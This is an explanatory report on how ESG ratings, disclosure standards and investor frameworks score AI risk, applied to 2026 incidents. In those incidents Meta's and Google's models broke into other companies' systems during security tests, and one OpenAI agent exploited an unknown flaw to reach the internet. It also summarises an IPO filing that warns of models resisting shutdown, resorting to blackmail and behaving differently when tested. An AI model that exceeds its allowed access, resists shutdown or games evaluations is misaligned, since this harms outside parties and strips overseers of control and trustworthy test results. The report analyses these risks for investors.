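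Agencies must publish an overview of their methods, including the topics each rating covers and whether it measures risks to the company, the company's effects on the world, or both. They must also say whether their topics correspond to those in the EU's reporting standards, which have no AI topic. The rules mention AI only once, where they require agencies to disclose whether they use it to collect data or produce ratings.

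Two further regulations, published on 28 July and applied retroactively from 2 July, set detailed requirements. According to A&O Shearman's *Delegated Regulations on transparency and integrity of ESG rating activities published* (2026), the first specifies what agencies disclose to the public, to their clients and to the companies they rate. The second covers the safeguards that separate ratings from an agency's other business. For example, an agency that advised an AI developer on its safety policies would have a reason to rate those policies generously. MSCI has a different potential conflict of interest because it sells indexes built from its own ratings.

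The regulation does not tell agencies what to rate, and it bars ESMA and governments from interfering with the content of ratings or the methods behind them. This protects agencies from political pressure, such as from a government that wants better ratings for its national AI champion. It also means ESMA cannot order an agency to add AI misuse to its method. An agency that ignored AI entirely would comply, as long as it described its method accurately.

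The new duties have had little time to produce information about how agencies treat AI. MSCI's published methodology already showed the largest gap, the lack of an AI key issue. The new disclosures could add finer detail, such as whether an agency counts the misuse of a model as a product safety failure. Clients may learn more than the public, since the rules set separate disclosures for each.

The regulation may matter more for new products than for existing ones. FMA's *ESG Ratings Regulation*, a notice from the Austrian financial regulator, describes ESG ratings as standardised ratings of environmental, social and governance characteristics or risks. A graded score of how well AI developers prevent misuse could fit that description, so a firm selling one to investors in the EU could need authorisation even if it did not call the score an ESG rating.

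## Frameworks built to score AI risk for investors

Analysts using the ESG frameworks described so far mostly have to fit AI under headings written for other subjects. Several organisations have built frameworks specifically for AI. Most of these suit investors who want to know whether a company such as a bank or a retailer uses AI sensibly, and only one grades AI developers on how well they have prepared for a catastrophe.

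### A checklist for any listed company

Alphinity, an Australian fund manager, and CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, interviewed 28 listed companies and studied 25 more from their desks. The result was a scoring kit, Alphinity and CSIRO's *The intersection of Responsible AI and ESG* (2024), built around the Australian government's eight AI ethics principles. The related research paper, *Integrating ESG and AI* (2024), found no earlier framework that gave investors practical tools for the job. An investor works through up to three steps:

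1. Look up how the company uses AI in a list of 27 uses across nine sectors, and give each use a high, medium or low risk level. The level depends on how the EU's AI Act classifies the use, what it does to people and the environment, and whether its effects could spread beyond one industry.
2. Check ten governance indicators and give one point for each that the company meets. A score of 0 to 3 is weak, 4 to 7 moderate, and 8 to 10 strong.
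3. If the first two steps raise concerns, put up to 42 detailed questions to the company's experts and score the answers from 0 to 5.

In the worked example, an Australian consumer company scores 5 out of 10. It earns points because its board is responsible for AI, a director has technology experience, its policy restricts sensitive uses such as facial recognition, someone is in charge of responsible AI, and the policy is part of its ordinary business processes. It loses points because it has no public AI policy, targets, staff training, internal tracking of AI incidents, or published metrics.

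The ten indicators are sensible for a retailer, but none covers tests for dangerous abilities, the most important subject for a developer of advanced models. A developer could score 10 while selling a model that helps people write malware. The indicator on tracking incidents comes closest to covering loss of control, but the company only has to report incidents to its own managers.

The kit mentions weapons and misinformation as ways AI can breach human rights, and it lists critical infrastructure among the high-risk uses. It emphasizes other issues, probably because it draws on interviews with companies that mostly buy or adapt AI. These companies consistently named data privacy and cybersecurity as the issues most material to AI, and none raised human rights.

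### What technology companies publish

The World Benchmarking Alliance, a non-profit that compares large companies on social and environmental goals, looks only at the technology industry. Its researchers read what 200 companies disclose and check it against a list of expectations. World Benchmarking Alliance's *Tech sector progress on AI accountability threatens to stall* gives the latest results:

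- 77 companies had published AI principles
- 41 had written respect for human rights into those principles
- 38 had committed to a regional or international AI framework
- 24 explained how they govern AI internally
- none showed that it had carried out a comprehensive human-rights impact assessment of its AI systems

The first figure has risen from 33 in 2021, but progress is slowing. Nine companies published principles for the first time in 2025, compared with 19 in 2024. Microsoft came closest to meeting the standard for impact assessments by commissioning a study of the technology it licenses to police forces.

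The Alliance emphasises the harms of discrimination, surveillance, misinformation and gender-based violence. Its item on impact assessments could also cover misuse in a cyberattack or a weapons programme, since the right to life is a human right, but this is the only item that every company fails.

Ranking Digital Rights, whose index builds on the UN Guiding Principles, examines algorithms more closely. Its indicators on algorithmic systems cover whether a company publishes its rules for developing and using them, explains how it ranks and recommends content, and assesses the risks to privacy, free expression and equal treatment. According to the World Benchmarking Alliance, the newest index found that major technology companies had adopted detailed new policies on algorithms and become more transparent about them. The indicators suit social networks and search engines, but it would be hard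 to fit in a risk such as an AI model's ability to find security flaws in a hospital's software.

### Nine categories and no thresholds

*Silicon Boundaries* (Thomä and Caldecott, 2026) lists the dangerous risks much more fully. The report, for the research group Theia Finance Labs and the University of Oxford, borrows the idea of planetary boundaries, the limits within which the Earth's natural systems stay stable. A silicon boundary is the point beyond which AI and related technologies destabilise society more than they benefit it. The project's website, Oxford Sustainable Finance Group's *Silicon Boundaries*, now lists 45 boundaries in nine categories. The table shortens their names.

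| Category | Examples | Closest AI risk |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Synthetic media; AI agents posing as people | Content harms |
| Social cohesion | Loneliness; polarisation | Content harms, in part |
| Political stability | Propaganda; "loss of human control" over tools that can manipulate markets | Misuse; loss of control |
| Economic participation | Lost jobs; market concentration | Jobs |
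| Health | Addictive design; wrong diagnoses | None directly |
| Safety and security | Cyberattacks; biological and chemical weapons; AI agents that institutions cannot contain | Misuse; loss of control |
| Financial stability | Overinvestment; trading algorithms that all react alike | None directly |
| Rights and consent | Mass surveillance; discrimination; systems that nobody can switch off | Privacy and bias; loss of control |
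| Environment | Energy, water and electronic waste | Energy and water |

Loss of control appears in three categories, but not in the SASB standards or MSCI's key issues. Thomä and Caldecott also treat irreversible damage as a central concern, so catastrophic harm fits their definition of a boundary.

However, the framework doesn't yet score any company, and the project team is still defining thresholds and indicators. Its comparison with climate change gives a limit of 1.5°C for warming but only question marks for screen time, digital services and computing power. A tonne of carbon dioxide does much the same damage whoever emits it, but the effect of a given amount of computing depends on what people use it for and how society responds. An investor could therefore learn little about one developer from a limit on total computing.

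Investors get four scenarios for how AI could affect society and the AI industry. In "Goldilocks", society absorbs AI without serious harm and AI investments hold their value. In "Luddite", regulation and public hostility protect society but hurt the industry. In "Gilded Cage", the industry is profitable but society is badly divided. In "Icarus", both suffer. A fund could use these scenarios to test its portfolio, but not to choose between two developers.

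### Grades for AI developers

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, compares AI developers. The fourth edition of its *AI Safety Index*, published in July 2026, covers nine companies. Staff collected evidence up to 3 June on 37 indicators in six domains, using company documents, news reports, safety benchmarks and a survey that five of the nine companies answered. Seven outside experts then graded the domains they knew best and chose how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades for each domain, and then averaged the domains.

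| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
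| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

Scores run from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+). "Existential safety" means preparation for extreme risks from future systems that match or exceed human abilities.

Misuse comes up mainly under risk assessment. Reviewers check whether a developer tests its models for dangerous abilities, lets outsiders test them before release, and pays people who report weaknesses. They also look for human uplift trials, which are controlled experiments on how much a model helps people cause harm. No company had run one on the flagship model the institute assessed. Loss of control comes up under existential safety, where reviewers consider how a company plans to control future systems and how it monitors the models it uses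 internally. One reviewer called Anthropic's plan "sensible but entirely inadequate", though Anthropic shares the highest grade in that domain.

An investor worried about catastrophe should read the domain grades, because the overall grade can hide a low grade in one domain. Each domain counts for one sixth of the overall score. If Anthropic had scored zero for existential safety, its overall score would have fallen by 0.2 to 0.3 points, and it would still have earned a C+.

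The institute's own views on AI policy also affect what it counts. Companies get credit on one indicator for answering the institute's survey and on another for endorsing a 2025 call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. Both indicators belong to the information sharing domain, and an investor who disagrees with the call might give that domain less weight.

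### The argument from diversified ownership

The usual reason for investors to pay for a score of harm to other people is that large funds own shares in nearly everything, so damage that one company does to the rest of the economy hurts their other investments. SHARE's *Investor Briefing on Responsible AI* (2026) calls this systemic materiality, which falls between financial and impact materiality.

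Take the invented developer from the first section, worth $3 trillion, with a 0.1% yearly risk of an accident that would wipe it out and cost everyone else $30 trillion. Suppose that a pension fund owns 0.1% of every listed company, and that $10 trillion of the outside damage would fall on other listed companies. After an accident the fund would lose:

- on its shares in the developer: 0.001 × $3 trillion = $3 billion
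- on its other shares: 0.001 × $10 trillion = $10 billion

At a probability of 0.1%, the fund's expected loss is $13 million a year. The safety programme in that example halved the risk for $5 billion a year. It would save the fund $6.5 million a year and cost it $5 million through its stake in the developer, so the fund should want the programme even though a board serving only the developer's shareholders would reject it.

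The result depends on how much of the damage reaches share prices. If other listed companies bore less than $7 trillion of it, the fund would side with the board. The calculation also leaves out harm to people, governments and private firms, so even a perfectly diversified fund would want less protection than society does.

A more awkward problem is that the same fund also owns the companies that profit from AI. If the safety programme delayed a model and the delay cost the developer's customers $20 billion in a year, the fund's share would be $20 million, more than its whole expected loss from the accident. In a survey cited in Majority Action's *AI Stewardship in Motion* (2026), 96% of 800 institutional investors said they were investing in AI-related opportunities. Diversified ownership gives such investors a reason to compare the two amounts, which requires some measure of the risk, but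 it doesn't guarantee that they will choose caution.

Few funds have adopted this view of AI. Railpen, which manages British railway workers' pensions, treats responsible technology as "a system-wide and financially material issue", its head of stewardship told Antoinette Giblin of Diligent Market Intelligence. According to Majority Action, an American group that campaigns for shareholder action, Railpen may vote against a director where AI has had an "egregious social impact" and governance was inadequate. Its policy doesn't require harm to shareholders first, whereas the pension funds of San Francisco and Vermont look at directors only after poor AI oversight has hurt shareholders. But the argument for this view works best for disasters large enough to move the whole market, and Railpen's policy lists only discrimination, misinformation, privacy violations, emissions and job losses as AI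 harms.

### Whether anyone can measure a catastrophe

The most serious objection to scoring these risks is that no such disaster has happened, so there is no data to check the scores against. If each of the nine graded developers had a 0.1% chance of causing a disaster each year, a disaster would be expected about every 111 years (1 ÷ 0.009). Investors could wait several lifetimes without learning whether companies graded C+ cause fewer disasters than companies graded F. MSCI, by contrast, can compare its health and safety scores with the number of workers who die.

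Defenders of scoring can reply that a rating can record a company's precautions without estimating the probability. Most precautions are visible now, and questions such as whether outsiders tested a model before release or whether a safety committee can stop a launch have factual answers. For example, the index's reviewers found that OpenAI's leadership can override its Safety Advisory Group, and an investor can see why that matters without a century of data.

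The reply works for comparing companies' precautions, but risk also depends on how dangerous each company's models are, which the index doesn't measure. DeepSeek stayed in this edition and got an F, although it had no model among the ten most capable when the institute chose the companies. A careless developer with weak models may well endanger fewer people than a developer with the strongest models and a C+.

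MSCI's formula, 7 − (exposure − management), suggests a way to combine the two. Suppose the developer with the strongest models has an exposure of 9 and a management score of 6, and the careless one has an exposure of 3 and a management score of 2:

- strongest models: 7 − (9 − 6) = 4
- careless developer: 7 − (3 − 2) = 6

The order reverses. Someone would have to choose the exposure scores, and basing them on results from tests of dangerous abilities would be more defensible than basing them on revenue or industry.

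Companies also cause part of the measurement problem. Reviewers complained that safety frameworks rarely contain quantitative thresholds, so outsiders cannot tell what evidence would trigger stronger safeguards. Developers could add such thresholds without predicting a catastrophe.

Expert judgement adds uncertainty. ESG agencies often disagree about the same company, and there is no reason to expect AI specialists to agree more. When grading governance at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, the reviewers differed over how to treat a lack of evidence. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers see the average but not how much the grades varied.

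### Rewarding paperwork

Critics often say that ESG scores reward companies for writing policies. The objection fits the Alphinity and CSIRO checklist fairly well, since a company can meet most of its indicators by appointing people and publishing documents. It also fits the Alliance's benchmark, although the problem is visible in that benchmark's results. If the benchmark had checked only for published principles, 77 companies would have passed, but none of them had shown that they carried out impact assessments.

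The AI Safety Index is less vulnerable because some of its evidence comes from outside the companies. Benchmark results come from testing the models, and the domain on current harms includes lawsuits and incidents. The reviewers also compared whistleblowing policies with practice. They thought Meta's policy was reasonable but marked the company down for enforcing an agreement that barred criticism of it. Most of the evidence is still what companies choose to release. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it has to assume official reports are truthful and that it cannot easily distinguish a secretive company from a careless one. It does not assess how well developers protect their model weights, because they rarely disclose those protections.

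Published promises are still useful because outsiders can notice when a company breaks or withdraws them. If the earlier pledges to pause development had been private, the reviewers could not have reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or voided them.

### Leaving safety to regulators

Another objection is that catastrophic risk is a matter for governments. Regulators, unlike fund managers, can inspect a laboratory, demand documents and stop a release. A good grade might do harm if politicians took it as a sign that the market was already managing the problem.

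According to Axios' summary of the index in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have put a lasting alternative in place. One panel at an event described by PRI saw customers' demand for responsible AI suppliers as a driver of better governance where regulation is absent.

Regulation also seems to make investors more active. Majority Action attributes European and British investors' lead over American ones to the EU's AI Act and to broader ideas of what pension trustees owe their members. It expects state laws in California, New York, Colorado and Illinois to give American funds a firmer basis for acting. The institute already gives its reviewers several such laws as background. Scoring would improve if those laws required the release of more test results, so scoring and inspection can work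 together. If a government could do only one, though, inspection would be the better choice.

### Who uses the frameworks

The World Benchmarking Alliance has the best-documented users. Its data supports the Collective Impact Coalition for Ethical AI. The Alliance's *Plugging the AI transparency gap* (2025) reports that the coalition had 64 investors with $11.3 trillion under management by November 2025. Since 2022, 52 of 76 companies have responded in some way to the coalition's investors. In its first phase, 19 of the 44 companies it approached published their first AI principles, and some companies acknowledged that the coalition had prompted or hastened a disclosure. The largest American cloud companies, which are among those whose models and data centres matter most for misuse, have mostly avoided dialogue.

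Other investors have written their own tools. Federated Hermes, an asset manager, rates the "Responsible AI Maturity" of the companies it holds. It concentrates on makers of application software, which it considers "uniquely positioned to shape the responsible use of AI at scale", and on small and medium-sized companies, whose managers are easier for it to reach. The ratings cover five themes, including AI safety in high-risk uses, but this focus leaves out most developers of advanced models. Norges Bank, which manages Norway's sovereign wealth fund, and the British manager L&G publish expectations that include risk assessments and independent audits.

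Evidence that investors use the AI Safety Index is harder to find. The institute invites comments from policymakers, researchers and practitioners, and says it values regulators' comments most. The index's grades also apply to the AI business rather than the listed parent, so a shareholder in Alphabet would have to decide how much weight to give a C for Google DeepMind.

Demand from the biggest funds is still weak. In February 2026 Majority Action reported that none of the 25 largest American asset managers or 25 largest American public pension funds explicitly mentioned AI in their voting policies. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Role of Investors in AI Governance* (2026), which drew on roundtables with 62 institutional investors and 60 interviews, noted that people who work on AI governance pay little attention to what investors could do.

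## How the frameworks handle AI models that broke into other companies in 2026

In 2026 two of the largest listed technology companies, Meta and Google's parent Alphabet, confirmed that their AI models had got into other businesses' computer systems during tests. The companies reported little damage, but the cases are useful for applying each framework's rules to real events.

### The two incidents

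Meta confirmed on 5 August that one of its models had hacked another company during a cybersecurity test. *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Gold, 2026) quotes Meta as blaming "a misconfiguration by Irregular", the independent firm that ran the test and accidentally gave the model internet access. Meta promised a "full retrospective" once it had the facts. Irregular said that this was the same fault in its test environment that Anthropic had disclosed a week earlier, and that the model had not escaped from a sandbox (a sealed-off test environment). The Straits Times' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* also reports a claim by The Information, a technology news site, that the model had altered the other company's internal environment.

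Google's case became public six weeks later, on 18 September, when the company confirmed that its Gemini model had accessed protected systems at three companies in May during another test by Irregular. According to Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026), the fictional company in the test shared its name with a real internet domain, and Gemini treated real systems as part of the exercise. Google said that the model stopped once it determined that the systems belonged to real companies, and that it did no damage. The company also said that the incident was not misalignment, meaning a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend.

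Qazinform's *Google says Gemini breached 3 companies during security test* reports that Irregular told Google at the end of July, and that Google saw no need for public disclosure because Gemini's safety mechanisms had stopped the model. Google confirmed the incidents some weeks later, only after The Wall Street Journal reported on them, according to The Brussels Times' *Google's Gemini accessed three external computers guessing login credentials during test*.

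Neither case was misuse, since nobody intended harm. Whether they count as loss of control depends on the definition. The models acted outside their developers' authority, and Google could not have stopped Gemini because it learned of the break-ins about two months later. But the models did not resist anyone, and Gemini stopped by itself. The strict definition in the *International AI Safety Report*, under which regaining control must be extremely costly or impossible, clearly excludes both cases. They are at most small-scale examples under the broader definition, and many people would call them testing accidents.

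### What the rules would record

| Framework | What it would record | Reason | Level of coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| SASB internet standard | Nothing | The metric counts breaches of the company's own data | Absent |
| IFRS S1 | A risk, if managers judged it material | It covers any sustainability risk that could affect the company's prospects | General clause |
| MSCI rating | A controversy, probably moderate at most | Public allegations are enough to open a case | After an incident |
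| ISS Corporate Rating | Possibly a potential or moderate case | Researchers look for breaches of norms such as the UN Guiding Principles | After an incident |
| ISS QualityScore | Nothing | It asks about AI oversight, skills and policies | Absent, although it names AI |
| UN Guiding Principles | A harm to assess and respond to, if it affected people | They cover harms a company causes or contributes to | General clause |
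| ESRS | A section that the company writes itself, if the harm is material | The standard on users does not cover outsiders | General clause |
| EU fund indicator | Nothing, unless someone finds a breach of UN or OECD norms | It counts holdings in companies that breach the norms | After an incident |

Under the SASB metrics, the incident could appear in the wrong company's report. If the four companies that the models broke into used the standards, and the models had reached their users' data, those four would count the breaches and Meta and Google would not.

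Neither parent company has to apply IFRS S1 in the United States. Under that standard, future risk is a better argument for disclosure than the cost of one break-in, which would hardly matter to companies of this size. A company must reassess its risks after a significant event, so managers would have to consider whether the same mistake could let a more capable model into a bank or a hospital.

#### The effect on an MSCI rating

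MSCI could have opened a case on Alphabet only after the story became public in September, four months after the break-ins. Without the newspaper's investigation, there might never have been a case. None of these frameworks clearly required Google to disclose the incidents, so its view that it did not have to seems correct under them.

The severity would be low on MSCI's scale. The companies' role is more debatable. Meta attributes the error to Irregular, which suggests that Meta's role was indirect. But Meta supplied the model, chose the tester and could have insisted on proof that the test had no internet connection, so an analyst could reasonably call its role direct.

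The points MSCI would deduct are a guess, but the effect on the letter is easy to work out. Take the invented AA company from the section on MSCI, whose adjusted score was 7.67. Privacy carried a quarter of its weight and the industry benchmarks were 3 points apart. If MSCI deducted 0.3 points from its privacy score, the adjusted score would fall by:

0.3 × 0.25 ÷ 3 × 10 = 0.25

The company would drop to 7.42 and keep its AA. A deduction of about 0.63 points would bring it down to 7.14, the bottom of the AA band, but it would take about 0.75 points to change the rating, because a company keeps its rating until its score is 0.1 past the threshold.

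#### The effect on the ISS scores

The effect is smaller under ISS STOXX's formula. Suppose a company has a grade of 3 for product safety and data privacy, a topic that makes up 30% of its rating. A moderate case lowers the topic's grade to (0.95 × 3) + (0.05 × 1) = 2.90 and the overall rating by 0.30 × 0.10 = 0.03, about an eighth of one letter grade.

Even that is uncertain, because the UN Guiding Principles protect people and the known victims are companies. The researchers would probably need evidence that the models had exposed personal data or harmed people in another way. The QualityScore would not change, because a company could give the same answers about its AI committee, skilled directors and policies before and after a break-in.

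#### What the model did next

Irregular's error affected several developers, but their models reacted differently. Gemini stopped when it recognised real companies, while Anthropic's Claude carried on, according to Qazinform. An investor worried about loss of control should care more about this difference than about the damage, because it shows how each model behaves when a barrier fails. MSCI and ISS STOXX classify cases mainly by the harm done, so if the damage was the same, a developer whose model stopped would receive much the same score as one whose model continued.

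To record the difference, an analyst would need to ask whether the model recognised that it had left the test, whether it stopped, and how long the developer took to find out. Google took about two months. That delay is more worrying than the lack of damage suggests, because a developer that learns of a break-in two months later cannot limit the harm done in the meantime.

#### Human rights and the EU rules

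A human-rights assessment would be most useful before the hacking test. Under Principle 18 of the UN Guiding Principles, companies should assess potential harms before a new activity, which here means asking what the model could reach if the setup were wrong. Meta and Google would probably have contributed to any harm to people, rather than causing it alone, because a contractor made the error. They would still owe the victims a remedy. Google says it made sure the three companies knew about the break-ins, which is part of a remedy.

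Under Principle 21, companies whose activities pose risks of severe harm should report formally and publicly. Google could argue that harmless break-ins are not severe, but the test was run because the model might be good at attacking computer systems, so the activity's risk was greater than the harm it caused.

The EU's reporting standards would cover these incidents late, if at all. The first statements would cover 2027 for a large European subsidiary and 2028 for the whole group, so the 2026 break-ins would matter mainly as evidence of a continuing risk. The standard on consumers and end-users doesn't apply, because the companies that the models entered weren't involved in the tests as users of Gemini or Muse Spark. The draft rules for non-EU groups would also let those groups leave out most impacts unrelated to the EU. Neither Meta nor Google has named the companies involved, so outsiders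 cannot tell whether any are in Europe.

A fund manager would very likely report that 0% of the fund is in breach, because MSCI fails a company on its norms screen only for a red flag, and nothing here comes close to one. A fund with 8% of its money in Alphabet and 8% in Meta would therefore show the same share in breach as a fund that held neither.

### What outsiders can learn from grades and reports

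Readers can't tell from Alphabet's and Meta's public letter grades whether MSCI took the incidents into account. The calculation above suggests the letters would stay the same whether or not MSCI opened a case. Even a change would prove little, because another issue could have caused it.

MSCI's case reports give clients more detail, but no finding on whether the allegations are true. The reports carry a notice that cases reflect public allegations which MSCI has neither investigated nor endorsed, according to *Coalition Applauds MSCI's Actions to Safeguard Against Bias in ESG ratings*, a press release reprinted by esguniversity. The release came from a coalition of American Jewish organisations that had pressed MSCI over its treatment of companies linked to Israel. Companies can add their own rebuttals to the reports. A report on Gemini could therefore include Google's statement that the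 behaviour was not misalignment, without an independent assessment of who was right.

The two companies' annual reports for 2026 are due in 2027. Investors could check whether the companies mention the break-ins, whether they describe such events as having happened or only as possible, and what they now require of outside testers. Meta's promised retrospective would be a better source on those requirements than a sustainability report, since it concerns this one incident.

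Sustainable funds are under pressure over these holdings, but much of that pressure isn't about the break-ins. *The AI backlash is hitting sustainable investors* (Ellmen, 2026) describes how these investors bought Big Tech before the AI boom and now find the shares harder to justify. The article begins with data centres, whose development New York State has paused for a year and more than 500 American municipalities have blocked or curbed. ESG frameworks already measure energy and water better than other AI subjects, so this pressure gives rating agencies little reason to add questions about break-ins.

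### The risks in Anthropic's prospectus

US securities law has led Anthropic to disclose more about AI risk than any ESG framework has. Companies that sell shares to the public must tell investors about the risks to their money. Anthropic published its registration statement on 26 October 2026 and began trading on 19 November at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026).

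Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports that risk factors fill 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's filing. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI and went public in June, used 38 pages for its risk factors. The table sorts some of Anthropic's risks into the categories from the first section.

| AI risk | What Anthropic told investors |
|---|---|
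| Privacy, bias and content harms | Hackers could steal users' personal data; its technology could help to spread misinformation |
| Effects on energy, water and jobs | Opposition to data centres, and demand for power and water, could raise costs; AI may disrupt the economy |
| Misuse | Criminals or others could use its models for cyberattacks or to develop weapons, including biological ones |
| Loss of control | Models could resist shutdown, conceal information, resort to blackmail or gain access to other people's systems |
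| Catastrophic harm | Advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" |

Anthropic's IPO filing covers every category, including the last three, which SASB and MSCI leave out. Anthropic cites the year's cybersecurity incidents as an example in the section on AI systems acting by themselves, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. It also warns that a serious incident at any developer could bring a public backlash and new regulation that would hurt its own business. By that reasoning, the break-ins by Meta's and Google's models were a financial risk to Anthropic's shareholders.

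Anthropic covered these subjects on the basis of financial materiality alone, which supports those who say that IFRS S1's general clause is enough. But a company has less incentive to disclose under IFRS S1, where it risks little by keeping quiet about a remote danger. After a share sale, investors who lose money can sue over a risk that the company left out, so its lawyers prefer to include everything. Blaine Townsend of the asset manager Bailard told Raimonde, in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of power, water and climate-related risks*, that investors need a real accounting of the costs to society and the environment, not just "risk factors written to protect against liability".

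The length of a company's risk factors is a poor guide for the same reason. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, counts 69,800 words for Anthropic and 15,600 in Meta's listing. Quantinuum, which makes quantum computers and does not train chatbots, had 50,400.

#### How much the warnings tell an investor

Commentators disagree on whether Anthropic was frank. Mills calls these the wildest risk factors ever to appear in a listing. The blogger thezvi argues in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the document mentions existential risk only briefly, treats the difficulty of aligning models as an ordinary engineering matter, and plays down how much the company would sacrifice for safety. Both can be right, since a warning that is extreme by Wall Street standards may still seem mild to people who expect a disaster.

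Anthropic's IPO filing contains more warnings than metrics. Wang and Soni (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing*, reviewed a draft in September and found no figure for spending on safety research. Anthropic had said separately that about 6% of its AI research computing went to safety work in a sample week in July. That figure covers only one week and depends on what the company counts as safety.

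The most useful admission for anyone scoring developers is Anthropic's statement to investors that its models may be aware of being tested, which creates "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". A model that behaves well only when watched would pass the tests that an agency might want to count. Incidents such as Irregular's provide unusual evidence because Gemini and Claude seem to have mistaken real systems for part of an exercise, and what they did when they noticed the difference is hard to learn from an ordinary test.

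Anthropic also said damages from a catastrophic incident could be too large to insure, according to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. Shareholders would lose no more than the value of their shares, so the warning gives them little financial reason to care how large those damages might be.

### Ratings of Anthropic

The day before Anthropic's shares began trading, Johnson (2026) reported in *Anthropic labeled 'high risk' as investors' concerns rise pre-IPO* that investors saw ESG risks in the company's business model and finances. MSCI and the ISS Corporate Rating both use letter grades, so the "high risk" label does not correspond to a grade from either.

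The agency KBRA gave Anthropic a credit rating of BB+ in June, one notch below investment grade, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's $900 billion AI spending plan raises junk bond fears*. Moody's, S&P and Fitch had not published ratings of the company by late October. Bond investors worry most about the roughly $900 billion that Anthropic has committed to spend, nearly all of it on computing and power. A credit rating measures whether a company can repay its debts, so a model that might help someone build a weapon would affect its developer's rating only through lawsuits, fines or lost sales.

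Anthropic will enter MSCI's main indexes sooner than most companies do. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic To Join MSCI Large Cap And FTSE Global Indexes* reports that MSCI announced it would add the shares at the close of 30 November, eleven days after trading began. The decision depended on the company's market value. Index funds then have to buy the shares, whatever grade MSCI's ESG analysts eventually give.

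That grade may depend more on voting rights than on AI safety. The seven founders hold a single share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a trust of five people with no financial interest in the company will be able to elect a majority of the board. MSCI's governance score covers ownership and control, and arrangements that leave outside shareholders outvoted usually lower it. Anthropic says it puts its mission first, and the trust, which has no shares to protect, could in principle stop a dangerous release that ordinary shareholders would want. Thezvi doubts that it would, and describes the trust as a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. Whether or not the trust would step in, an ISS recommendation to vote against a director would have little effect.

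Anthropic expects ESG investors to judge it mainly on subjects other than break-ins by AI models. It warned that some might refuse to buy its shares if they considered its ESG policies inadequate. According to Raimonde, it singled out concerns about how AI affects society and the environment, including AI's use of electricity, water and critical minerals. SpaceX's first filing did not mention climate change, and the company later added water scarcity as a risk.

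OpenAI may list as early as 2027, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO*. During a test, one of OpenAI's agents got onto the internet by exploiting a previously unknown vulnerability, without any mistake by a contractor. An OpenAI prospectus would have to treat the break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, as an event that has already happened.
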